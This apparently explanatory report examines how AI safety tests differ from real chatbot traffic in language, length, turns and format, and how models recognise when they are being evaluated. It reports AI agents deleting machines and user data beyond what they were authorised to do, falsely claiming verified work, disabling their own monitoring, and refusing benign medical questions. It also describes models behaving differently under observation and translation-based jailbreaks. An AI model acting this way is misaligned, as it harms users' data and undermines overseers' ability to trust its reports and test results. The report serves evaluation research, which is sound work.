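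In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, which could have meant clearing certain cells or removing whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user lost all their data. A grader who saw only the request and the code might well have passed the reply, because only the user's next message revealed the mistake. In another case, ChatGPT kept promising to work on something in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours.

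Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The judges also reproduced known differences between models without being told what to look for. For example, they found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but had more problems with conversational tone.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsens are twice as likely to contain a violation. This helps in deciding which conversations to read, but reading only those would miss most violations. If mood worsened in 5% of conversations (an invented figure), they would include only about 10% of the conversations with violations. In the other 90%, the user would have seemed content or simply left. A user who believes a fabricated fact has no reason to be annoyed, and many people enjoyed the sycophantic version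 of GPT-4o.

Users also get upset for reasons unrelated to the model, and the judges can misread them. One conversation was flagged because a user had ChatGPT rewrite increasingly desperate pleas for a gift card, and a judge took the pleas as signs of the user's own distress. The pleas may have been part of a romance scam, and Sheahan considers it fortunate that the conversation was flagged.

More capable judges did better on a test set labelled by human experts. GPT-5 found more of the real problems than the older models o3 and o1 and judged their severity more accurately. But bad behaviour is rarer in real traffic than in the test set, so a larger share of the judges' diagnoses there would be false alarms. This makes the method better suited to discovering kinds of failure than to estimating how common they are.

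### Agents that go beyond their instructions

A coding agent can do damage before the user can react. The GPT-5.6 card describes a case in which an OpenAI employee authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a remote server). The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking and began a destructive cleanup. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work. In another case, the agent edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it hadn't.

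OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to agents reading instructions permissively, assuming they may do anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company disclosed two cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

The GPT-5.6 card also shows that a curated test and a replay of real work can give different results for the same model. In a test of whether agents overwrite users' data, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites and matched it on a measure that also required finishing the task. OpenAI then had both models continue real coding sessions by its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. In these sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that a reasonable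 user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring of real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size.

These results are compatible because the replay covered many more kinds of misbehaviour than overwriting data. But someone who saw only the curated test would have thought that little had changed. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low and cautions that outside users may see different rates, because its staff often use the highest reasoning settings, which may make the model more persistent.

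In simulated ChatGPT conversations, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. A developer who tested only chat could have concluded that the new model was more honest overall.

*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that within a week of GPT-5.6 Sol's release, three outside developers said the model had gone beyond its assigned work and deleted local files or live data. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had investigated a handful of such reports (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deletions happened most often when users had given the agent full access to their computer, without a sandbox to contain its actions. To create a temporary folder, the agent would try to redirect the setting that points to the user's home folder, and would then delete the home folder by mistake.

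## Language, length and form of real prompts

A typical safety test prompt is one short, tidy English sentence with no conversation before it. Nearly half of the turns in WildChat are in other languages, about three in five follow earlier messages, and a few contain whole pasted documents. Language and conversation length can both change how safely a model behaves, but the size of the effect varies a lot between models, and much of the strongest evidence comes from deliberate attacks rather than ordinary use.

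### The languages people use

Zhao and colleagues used language-detection software to label each turn in WildChat, and they give a similar breakdown for LMSYS-Chat-1M.

| Language | WildChat turns | LMSYS-Chat-1M turns |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.9% | 78.0% |
| Chinese | 13.4% | 2.5% |
| Russian | 11.6% | 2.8% |
| French | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| German | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Other | 14.7% | 11.3% |

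Neither column is a good estimate for AI users in general. About 16% of WildChat's IP addresses were in Russia and 10% in China. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in either country, so a free substitute probably attracted more people there than elsewhere. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues found that Portuguese was the most common language after English, though it is counted under "other" in the table.

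People also discuss different subjects in different languages. Using Clio, Tamkin and colleagues found that economics, ageing populations, and anime and manga came up more often in non-English conversations with Claude than in English ones. Elder care was especially common in Japanese and Chinese conversations. English test prompts translated into Japanese will therefore still mostly cover the subjects that English speakers raise.

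Anthropic's classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, but we can't tell from this whether they make more mistakes in, say, Spanish conversations in general.

Some people mix languages within a message. Someone might ask, "Can you make this email *thoda* formal?", using the Hindi word for "a little". Millions of South Asian internet users commonly write in a mixture of Hindi and English, according to *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026). A table that assigns one language to each turn can't show how often this happens.

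### The languages of safety tests

English dominates public safety tests much more than it does WildChat. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published by December 2024. Of these, 113 were only in English and ten only in Chinese. Another five each covered a single other language, none of them Russian, WildChat's third most common language. The remaining 16 combined English with other languages. One of these covers 106 languages, but by automatic translation from English.

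*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that the language gap was growing, according to a later review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026).

Mustafa and Wu looked mainly for multilingual and non-English work, so their sample should have better language coverage than the field as a whole. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks they examined focus on low-resource languages, meaning languages with little digital text to train a model on. Eighteen do not account for dialects or mixed languages. This second count is somewhat uncertain, because two raters who separately scored a subset agreed only slightly better than chance on this point. The researchers then tightened their definitions.

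Many multilingual tests start from English prompts, and translation can damage them. When asked to translate unsafe material for one Chinese and English benchmark, ChatGPT refused some of it and altered some of the answers. In another project, 71% of the Bengali translations had errors before models and people revised them, and 12% still did afterwards. Writing prompts in each language avoids these problems but takes far more work. A hate speech dataset for 15 African languages needed more than 20 institutions.

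In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. Sexual content is the most common kind of flagged message in the public chat logs, so this is a large gap for anyone testing a chatbot for Swahili speakers.

### Differences in safety between languages

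The best-known results are from older models. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful English prompts into low-resource languages jailbroke GPT-4 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. In a 2024 study, harmful output was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

A threefold gap in failure rates between languages may change the overall rate less than one would expect. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of turns in the six languages named in the table and on 0.3% of turns in all the others (invented figures). With WildChat's mix of languages, the overall rate would be about 0.13%, so a test confined to the six languages would underestimate it by less than a quarter. Speakers of the other languages would get bad replies three times as often, but the overall rate would not show this difference.

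Recent models do better in widely used languages. In Anthropic's single-message tests of Claude Mythos Preview, results differed minimally between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. These do not include languages like Hausa or Zulu, where one would expect the largest gaps.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 6,000 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health, translated into 12 South Asian languages. Results agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time, but twelve languages offer many chances to disagree. If a prompt counts as agreement only when all twelve results match, each language could independently match the usual result about 84% of the time, and total agreement would still be only about 12%. An inconsistency of 16% would be serious, but it would not mean that changing the language nearly always changes the verdict.

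Part of a measured gap between languages can also come from the grader. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared unsafe prompts in ten African languages with their English translations. With an existing grader, models seemed to refuse few of the unsafe prompts in most of the African languages but more of the English translations. The researchers' own grader detected more refusals in the African languages, partly, they suggest, because it could process longer texts without cutting them off.

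The language of a prompt can also affect how often a model refuses needlessly. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused in eight of its 400 replies in Zulu (2.0%), six of 400 in Swahili (1.5%) and none in English. These counts are small, but they make up 14 of GPT-4o's 16 refusals across all nine languages. The newer GPT-5.4 refused two of 3,600 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

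A model can give fewer unsafe replies in one language than in another and still be more oversensitive. On one benchmark in Mustafa and Wu's review, Claude was less likely to give unsafe replies in Arabic and Thai than in English, but more likely to be oversensitive. A tester who measured only unsafe replies would have concluded that Claude worked better in Arabic and Thai than in English.

Filters around a model may have larger language gaps than the model itself. On a test from Singapore, the WildGuard classifier, built for English, scored 79 out of 100 on Singlish (an English-based creole) and 2 on Tamil. The score combines the share of harmful messages a filter catches with how often its flags are correct. Another kind of defence blocks text that a model rates as improbable, on the theory that attacks look unusual. It blocked 87% of harmless Bengali queries and 98% of harmless queries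 in mixed languages.

### Mixed languages and informal speech

Mixing languages can weaken a model's refusals. In one experiment that Mustafa and Wu describe, attacks that switched languages within a sentence succeeded 46.7% more often than attacks in English. But the test combined up to ten languages in a prompt, which people rarely do in everyday writing.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, split each harmful request into the phrase that asks for something, such as "write a script", and the phrase that describes the harmful act. They translated only one of the two into Chinese or Spanish, left the rest in English, and compared refusals on the same 190 requests.

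For Mistral Small 4, moving the Spanish from one phrase to the other changed the refusal rate by 13.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.4 to 18.9. For GPT-5.4-mini, the differences were at most two points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek showed differences of about five points in three of four comparisons, but none remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

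Which words are in which language can matter, at least for some models. But the two phrases differ in length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a phrase's role from the effect of the amount of foreign text. Software assembled the prompts from machine translations, and a bilingual person would probably switch languages in more natural places.

Tests also use more formal language than ordinary messages do. On an Indonesian benchmark covered in Mustafa and Wu's review, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe replies at substantially higher rates in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Translated test sets can easily miss this difference because translation tends to produce formal language.

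### Message and conversation length

Real messages are longer on average than test prompts, and their lengths vary enormously.

| Prompts | Average user message, in tokens | Standard deviation | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 296 | 1,609 | 2.5 |
| ShareGPT (one copy) | 94 | 626 | 3.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 70 | 143 | 2.0 |
| Requests sampled from AdvBench and HarmBench | Roughly 15–20 | Not available | 1 |

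The last row is an estimate based on Zhou and colleagues' sample, where the median request was about 75 characters, or around a dozen words.

WildChat's average message length of 296 tokens doesn't describe a typical message. The standard deviation is more than five times the average, and since lengths can't be negative, a small number of very long messages must account for most of the spread.

In an invented set of 100 messages, 97 have 30 tokens each and three are pasted reports of 9,000 tokens each. The average is 299 tokens and the standard deviation is about 1,530, both similar to WildChat's, but no message is close to 299 tokens long. The median is 30, and the three reports contain 90% of the text. A test set of 300-token prompts would match the average but resemble none of the messages in length. A developer would do better to sample short and long messages in their real proportions,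 then add more long ones if three in a hundred are too few to study.

The difference in average prompt length between WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M also comes partly from how length is measured. Both averages use Llama 2's tokenizer, which usually splits Chinese and Russian into more tokens than English text with the same meaning, and WildChat has far more of both languages. People who repeatedly pasted the same long template will have raised WildChat's average further.

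About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten. Long conversations account for a larger share of the model's replies than of conversations. The average conversation has 2.54 turns, so only about 39% of turns are opening ones, and the model answers the other 61% with earlier messages in its context. Conversations of more than ten turns contain at least 16% of all turns (3.7% × 11 / 2.54).

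By contrast, most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed use single turns, although developers such as Anthropic also test longer conversations.

### How people write to chatbots

Many real messages would look like mistakes if they appeared in a test set. One user types "how do i get rust of a bike chane". Another writes only "hi" or "thanks!!", or pastes an error message without asking anything. After half an hour on a spreadsheet, a user adds, "ok also whats a good name for a beagle".

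Some messages make sense only in context. "How much is too much?" is harmless after a question about salt in soup and may be urgent after a conversation about painkillers. A grader who sees only that message can't tell which reply would be safe.

Pasted text causes a different problem, because the user may not have written any of the alarming words in it. If a student pastes a chapter about a massacre and asks for a summary, a classifier may well flag the message for its violent content.

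Test prompts rarely look like real user prompts. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 safety datasets and found that about half were written by people, mostly the researchers who published them. Very few of the 144 contained natural exchanges between users and models, and 24 used multiple-choice questions as prompts.

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, measured how much generated questions differ from people's own. They were building a chatbot for students at one faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. They used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents and collected 322 real questions from 89 students in a survey.

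| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Three most common topics | 37% of questions | 59% of questions |
| Questions about class schedules | 8% | 27% |
| No single document with the answer | 0% | 49% |

A generated question might ask what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, whereas one student just wrote "Timetable?". The generator also produced no questions about the academic calendar, which accounted for 7.5% of students' questions.

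These differences affected the results. The search component ranked the right document in its top five results for 82–90% of the generated questions, but for only 53–55% of the students' questions that had a right document. The version that did best on the generated questions was slower and did no better than the others on the students' questions.

This study tested search rather than safety, covered one faculty, and used a generator on its default settings. The students were answering a survey, and they might write more to a chatbot that could reply. WildChat's messages are long on average, so real messages aren't always shorter than generated ones. A generator that writes every question as a full sentence will tend to miss both one-word queries such as "Timetable?" and long pasted documents with a short question attached, such as a forty-page contract with "can they do this" at the end.

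### Rewording a request

Rewording a prompt slightly can change whether a model refuses it. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) identified words that seemed to trigger needless refusals, then used a language model to rephrase prompts without those words while keeping the meaning. Models answered more of the rephrased safe prompts, often nearly all of them, but also more of the unsafe ones. The increase on unsafe prompts was only moderate in newer models such as Llama 3.1 8B.

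Because the researchers chose rewordings that removed the triggers, their results probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary variation. But they show a weakness in fixed test sets. If a model refuses "how do I kill a process on my computer?" because of the word "kill", evaluators can't tell from that refusal whether it would also refuse users who ask how to stop a frozen program.

The experiment changed words rather than spelling, so it doesn't show what effect typing mistakes have. A filter might miss a misspelled word, or the model might read the word correctly and respond as usual.

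### Long conversations

A model's replies can become less safe over many turns with a hostile user. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used a model to play such a user and followed conversations to a depth of 101. In one case, the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% at the start to roughly 45% by depth 11. The lowest share in the study was 15%, for Gemma-4-26B-A4B, an open model from Google.

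Llama Guard, a content filter from Meta, rated the simulated user's messages safer as the conversations went on, but the model's replies did not become correspondingly safer. The researchers suggest that once a model has started to help with a harmful aim, its earlier replies make further help more likely. They also point out that a message rated safe may still serve the same aim indirectly. A filter that checks one message at a time could therefore miss much of the harm.

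*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared stating a harmful objective in a single request with having a simulated user pursue it step by step. The objective stayed the same, so a more harmful aim could not explain any difference in output. All three models tested produced much more harmful output in the step-by-step version, even those that had seemed robust to the single request.

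Most users aren't attacking the model, and their follow-up messages can improve its replies. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a simulated user responded to unhelpful answers by explaining a harmless purpose. The replies became substantially more useful and only slightly more harmful. The researchers conclude that single-turn tests overstate the conflict between safety and usefulness.

Conversations can still go wrong without a simulated attacker. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, uses WildChat conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine but a later one broke a requirement. A test limited to opening messages would have missed all of these failures. The researchers selected the conversations because they contained later failures, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common this pattern is.

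*EUDAIMONIA* also cites a 2025 experiment in which models did 39% worse on average when a task's instructions were spread over several turns. The experiment measured performance rather than safety, but it suggests that models can lose track of what they should be doing even when nobody is pushing them to misbehave.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The statement was about people in distress, so it applies more directly to ordinary use than the experiments with hostile users do. OpenAI didn't say in it how often the safeguards fail or after how many messages.

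None of this separates the number of turns from the amount of text. A fifty-turn conversation gives the model a lot of text to process, but so does a single message containing a long contract. Single-turn tests with long documents would show whether length alone weakens safety training, but only tests with several turns would detect an effect from the model's own earlier replies.

### What text logs leave out

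A conversation's full text may not include everything the model needed to answer it. LMSYS-Chat-1M records an identifier, the model's name, the text, the detected language and the moderation labels for each conversation. WildChat adds the time, the user's approximate location and some browser details. Neither includes photos, attached files or voice recordings, which people now routinely send to AI assistants.

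Most public tests also use only text, including 34 of the 37 benchmarks Mustafa and Wu reviewed. One of the exceptions tests for toxic speech in 30 languages. A speaker's tone of voice can convey a threat that a transcript would not show.

It is harder to notice when an evaluation leaves out memory and system prompts. Some assistants remember details from earlier chats, such as a user's pregnancy or history of addiction, and a good answer about medicine may depend on them. The system prompt, which contains an app's standing instructions, can also matter a great deal, as Claude Fable 5.1's results with and without one showed.

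A replayed conversation can look safer than the original when the log is missing content such as images. Suppose someone photographed a mushroom and asked, "Can I eat this?" Given only the text, a new model will probably reply that it can't see a picture, and a grader will pass that reply. The replay doesn't test whether the model would call a poisonous mushroom edible if it saw the photo.

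## Measuring the distance between test prompts and real prompts

Comparing test prompts with real ones by subject, language or length gives a separate result for each. Researchers have two ways to measure the overall difference. The first is to convert every prompt into a list of numbers and calculate how far apart the two sets are. The second is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. The second method matters more for safety, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

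### Prompts as vectors

These lists of numbers, also called vectors, work like the embeddings that Clio sorts into clusters. The usual measure of how alike two vectors a and b are is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + …. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses three, one each for crime, cooking and code.

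| Prompt | Set | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| How do I pick a lock? | Test | (1, 0, 0) |
| How do I poison a soup? | Test | (4, 3, 0) |
| How long do I boil an egg? | Real | (0, 1, 0) |
| Why does this loop never end? | Real | (0, 0, 1) |

The two test prompts have a similarity of 4 / (1 × 5) = 0.8. The soup and egg questions have a similarity of 0.6, and the other three pairs of a test prompt and a real prompt have a similarity of 0, so the average similarity between the two sets is 0.15.

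Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and the 400 text behaviours in HarmBench with 9,089 randomly chosen opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each prompt was represented by two vectors, one based on its wording and one, from a small neural network, based on its meaning. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by wording and 0.19 by meaning. Their average similarity to the real messages was 0.057 by wording and 0.055 by meaning, less than a third as high.

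That ratio partly measures how narrow the benchmarks are. The average cosine similarity between two sets can never exceed the average within the narrower set, if each prompt's similarity to itself is counted. Real questions about cooking would also resemble one another more than they resemble traffic as a whole, but that wouldn't make them unrealistic. In the invented example, the egg question has an average similarity of 0.3 to the test prompts and 0 to the other real prompt. Kaur doesn't report how similar the real queries are to one another. If that figure were also about 0.055, real queries would be no closer to one another, on average, than to benchmark prompts.

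Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this problem by including the similarity within both sets:

MMD² = average k(test, test) + average k(real, real) − 2 × average k(test, real)

The function k measures the similarity of two prompts. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance, so the result is close to 0. With cosine similarity as k, and each prompt's similarity to itself again included, the invented example gives 0.9 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.15 = 1.1.

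With cosine similarity, MMD compares only the average directions of the two sets. Kaur instead used

k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|² / 2σ²)

where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. This version also detects differences in spread. As a check, Kaur calculated a second distance, sliced Wasserstein, which projects the vectors onto 500 random lines and measures how far one set would have to move along each line to match the other.

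The distances from the benchmarks to the real queries ranged from 0.014 to 0.020. Those between the two benchmarks ranged from 0.014 to 0.022, so AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from ordinary traffic. Kaur concludes that both cover a narrow and partly redundant region of adversarial prompts, but if they were largely redundant, they should probably be closer to each other than to the real queries. Kaur doesn't report the distance between two random samples of LMSYS queries, which would help to show how large 0.014 is. The benchmarks clearly differ from ordinary traffic, but these distances don't show whether the difference is large enough to affect a safety score.

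### From one distribution to another

Kaur's argument about two distributions doesn't depend on measuring the distance between them. A clean test result puts no limit on the failure rate in use, because all the failures may be on prompts that the test hardly covers. For example, about 61% of WildChat turns come after earlier messages, while a benchmark of single prompts has no such turns. A model that failed on every follow-up message and nowhere else would get a perfect score on the benchmark and fail on about 61% of turns in use. Nobody expects a model to be that bad, but this confidence comes from other knowledge about models, not from the benchmark.

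Estimating a model's failure rate in use from its failure rate on a test requires what Kaur calls a linking assumption. Reweighting by prevalence assumes that the model fails equally often on test prompts and real prompts of the same kind. A weaker assumption gives an upper limit. If no prompt is more than w times as common in real traffic as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate on the test. With w = 10, Kaur's limit of 0.57% after 520 prompts without a failure becomes 5.7% in use. AdvBench has no finite w, though, because it contains no ordinary requests, which make up most of real traffic.

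Two prompts can have nearly the same embedding vector and still get different replies, as the experiments on rewording showed. A small embedding distance between test prompts and real prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to both in the same way.

The real queries in Kaur's comparison also cover only part of real traffic. That traffic includes deliberate attacks, encoded requests and role-play meant to get around the rules, and Kaur points out that a benchmark could be far from ordinary use but close to these, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. A rough check may already be possible with the flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M or the copied jailbreaks in WildChat, but it would miss the politely worded attacks that classifiers overlook, which may matter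 most.

### Asking a model whether it is a test

The second method measures evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues were the first to measure this systematically, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked the models whether each transcript came from a test.

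Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues' *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports best AUROC scores of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

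In their own benchmark, Li and colleagues gave 12 newer models 746 transcripts and found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The scores also depend on how the question is worded, since using a fixed set of questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08.

The ratings also depended on which model had written the replies in a transcript. In one experiment, all six models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Models that appear to recognize tests may therefore be partly recognizing a writing style.

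Williams and colleagues found a much sharper separation when they had a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 classify whether each transcript of the model's own conversations was a test. Other monitors checked the model's chain of thought for statements that it was being tested and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how it will be graded or overseen.

| GPT-5.2 conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Model says in its reasoning that it is being tested | Metagaming |
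|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests (secretly working against instructions or oversight) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
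| OpenAI-Proof QA (difficult questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The first column corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.97, higher than any in *EvalDetectBench*, but this doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.2 is better than the other models at recognizing tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with a school assignment. GPT-5.2 also read finished transcripts, whereas a model during a test has only the text so far.

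None of the tests in the table is a plain set of harmful requests like HarmBench. Li and colleagues included one such set, StrongREJECT, and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified at least 90% of its transcripts as tests, whichever of the selected questions it was asked. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are real messages, so they should be harder to recognise by format, but Williams and colleagues don't report how often models recognise them as tests.

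### Format and purpose

A model that notices exam formatting may not understand that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two abilities with 5,733 prompts in which format and purpose varied independently. The prompts included some with a practical purpose that looked like benchmark questions, and tests that looked casual.

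The best open model reached an AUROC of only 0.622 on these prompts. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts to 0.491, no better than guessing. It classified nearly every prompt in benchmark format as a test, whatever the prompt's purpose. These models had at most 32 billion parameters, so larger models may depend less on format.

If models recognise tests mainly by their format, developers can make tests less recognisable by writing prompts the way users do, but this won't always be enough. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody currently gives to AI models. A model asked to do such a task could reasonably suspect a test even if the prompt were worded naturally.

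Replaying real conversations avoids both problems for everyday use. But the 5.12% in the table comes from GPT-5.2 responding to its own past conversations with users. In a pre-release forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations, and the earlier replies may not sound like the new model's. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected the ratings after they regenerated up to the last nine messages.

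Williams and colleagues' forecast for GPT-5.4 provides a partial check, since GPT-5.4 was continuing GPT-5.2's conversations. Statements that it was being tested appeared in GPT-5.4's reasoning in 2.7 of every 100,000 replayed turns, compared with 2.2 of every 100,000 in real traffic. The change of model therefore did not make these statements noticeably more common, though GPT-5.4 could have detected signs of a test without mentioning them.

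### Recognition that the model doesn't mention

Models often recognise tests without mentioning it. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified every SWE-Bench transcript as a test, but it never wrote in its reasoning on those tasks that its alignment was being tested. Li and colleagues treat the answer to a direct question as an upper limit on how often a model notices a test, since a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice unprompted. Unprompted comments give a lower limit. For SWE-Bench, these limits are 100% and 0%, so they don't narrow the estimate.

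The average rate of comments can also hide large differences between tests. The 26.80% for scheming combines 15 tests, and in eight of them GPT-5.2 never mentioned being tested. Almost all the comments came from one large test about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the rate was 43.68%. A task about evaluations may well prompt a model to think about them.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of test recognition in the internal activity of six open models. At the best point in each model, a simple classifier separated real WildChat prompts from prompts in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on the benchmark showed no sign of awareness, and prompts with a strong internal signal were hardly more likely to produce a comment about being tested. The internal signal may partly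 reflect format, since WildChat messages and benchmark prompts differ in many ways. Still, a tester can't treat the absence of such comments as evidence that a model is processing the situation as real.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's ability to recognise test prompts distorts its safety score only if it behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test prompts and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, its failure rate is about 0.11% in testing and 0.96% in use, so the test understates the true rate almost ninefold. These figures are invented, except for the recognition rates, which are approximate.

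Adding more test prompts doesn't help if the model recognises all of them as tests. Kaur observes that if a model switches to a single policy whenever it infers a test, the tester sees only the behaviour that policy produces. Ten thousand such prompts might show very precisely how the model behaves under observation but little about how it behaves otherwise.

The clearest evidence that models change their behavior when they recognize a test comes from tests of scheming. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites an experiment in which reasoning about being evaluated could reduce a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. In Williams and colleagues' study, a monitor model rated from 0 to 100 how much metagaming affected GPT-5.2's decisions. The ratings averaged 50.5 in scheming tests, 72.7 in reward-hacking tests, and 0.08 in real traffic. These ratings are one model's judgments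 of another's reasoning, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that removes the reasoning.

Evidence from ordinary harmful requests is more mixed. Nayan and colleagues tested 35 open models on 200 HarmBench prompts, both in their original form and with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original prompts.

| Added framing | Average compliance |
|---|---|
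| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% |
| This is a hypothetical situation | 18.1% |

The models complied less when told about a grader, as one would expect if they behave better under observation. But they complied even less when told that the situation was real, which doesn't fit well with Nayan and colleagues' description of benchmark scores as optimistic upper bounds on safety. Perhaps both framings make a request seem more serious. The averages also obscure big differences between models, since the hypothetical framing raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B. A sentence about a grader may also affect a model differently from its own suspicion that it is in a test.

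Recognizing a test can even make a model behave worse. Li and colleagues mention that a model may misbehave because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no real consequences. The test would then overstate the danger.

Developers have nonetheless begun to treat a model's awareness of being tested as a reason to distrust some results. In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. For Claude Haiku 4.5, released the same month, Anthropic didn't publish full results from three extreme scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. It explained, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that the model had often said it was being tested and had probably recognised the scenarios even when it didn't say so. Heidari and colleagues cite a later case in which an outside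 evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment for the same reason.

The problem has continued in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models do, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. It reports "only modest behavioral effects" from this so far. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI now advises readers of that model's system card to consider the findings on evaluation awareness when interpreting the absence of observed failures.

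Such rates aren't comparable between companies, because each uses its own scenarios and monitors. A rate of 41% on tests of extreme behaviour is also weak evidence of the rate on 1,000 ordinary chat messages, which may contain nothing for the model to notice.

### Realistic wording and unsafe replies

Testers might try to solve the recognition problem by making prompts sound real, but realistic prompts may be worse at exposing unsafe behaviour. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PQR* with a shopping assistant built on a small open model. Their program, also called PQR, repeatedly rewrites questions so that they make the assistant fail but still sound like something a shopper would ask.

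This worked well for finding unhelpful answers. In one case, PQR produced a question asking how many audio inputs a television had and whether a certain cable would fit. The assistant gave the number of inputs and ignored the cable. Shoppers often ask two-part questions, so a tester can find this failure with an ordinary prompt.

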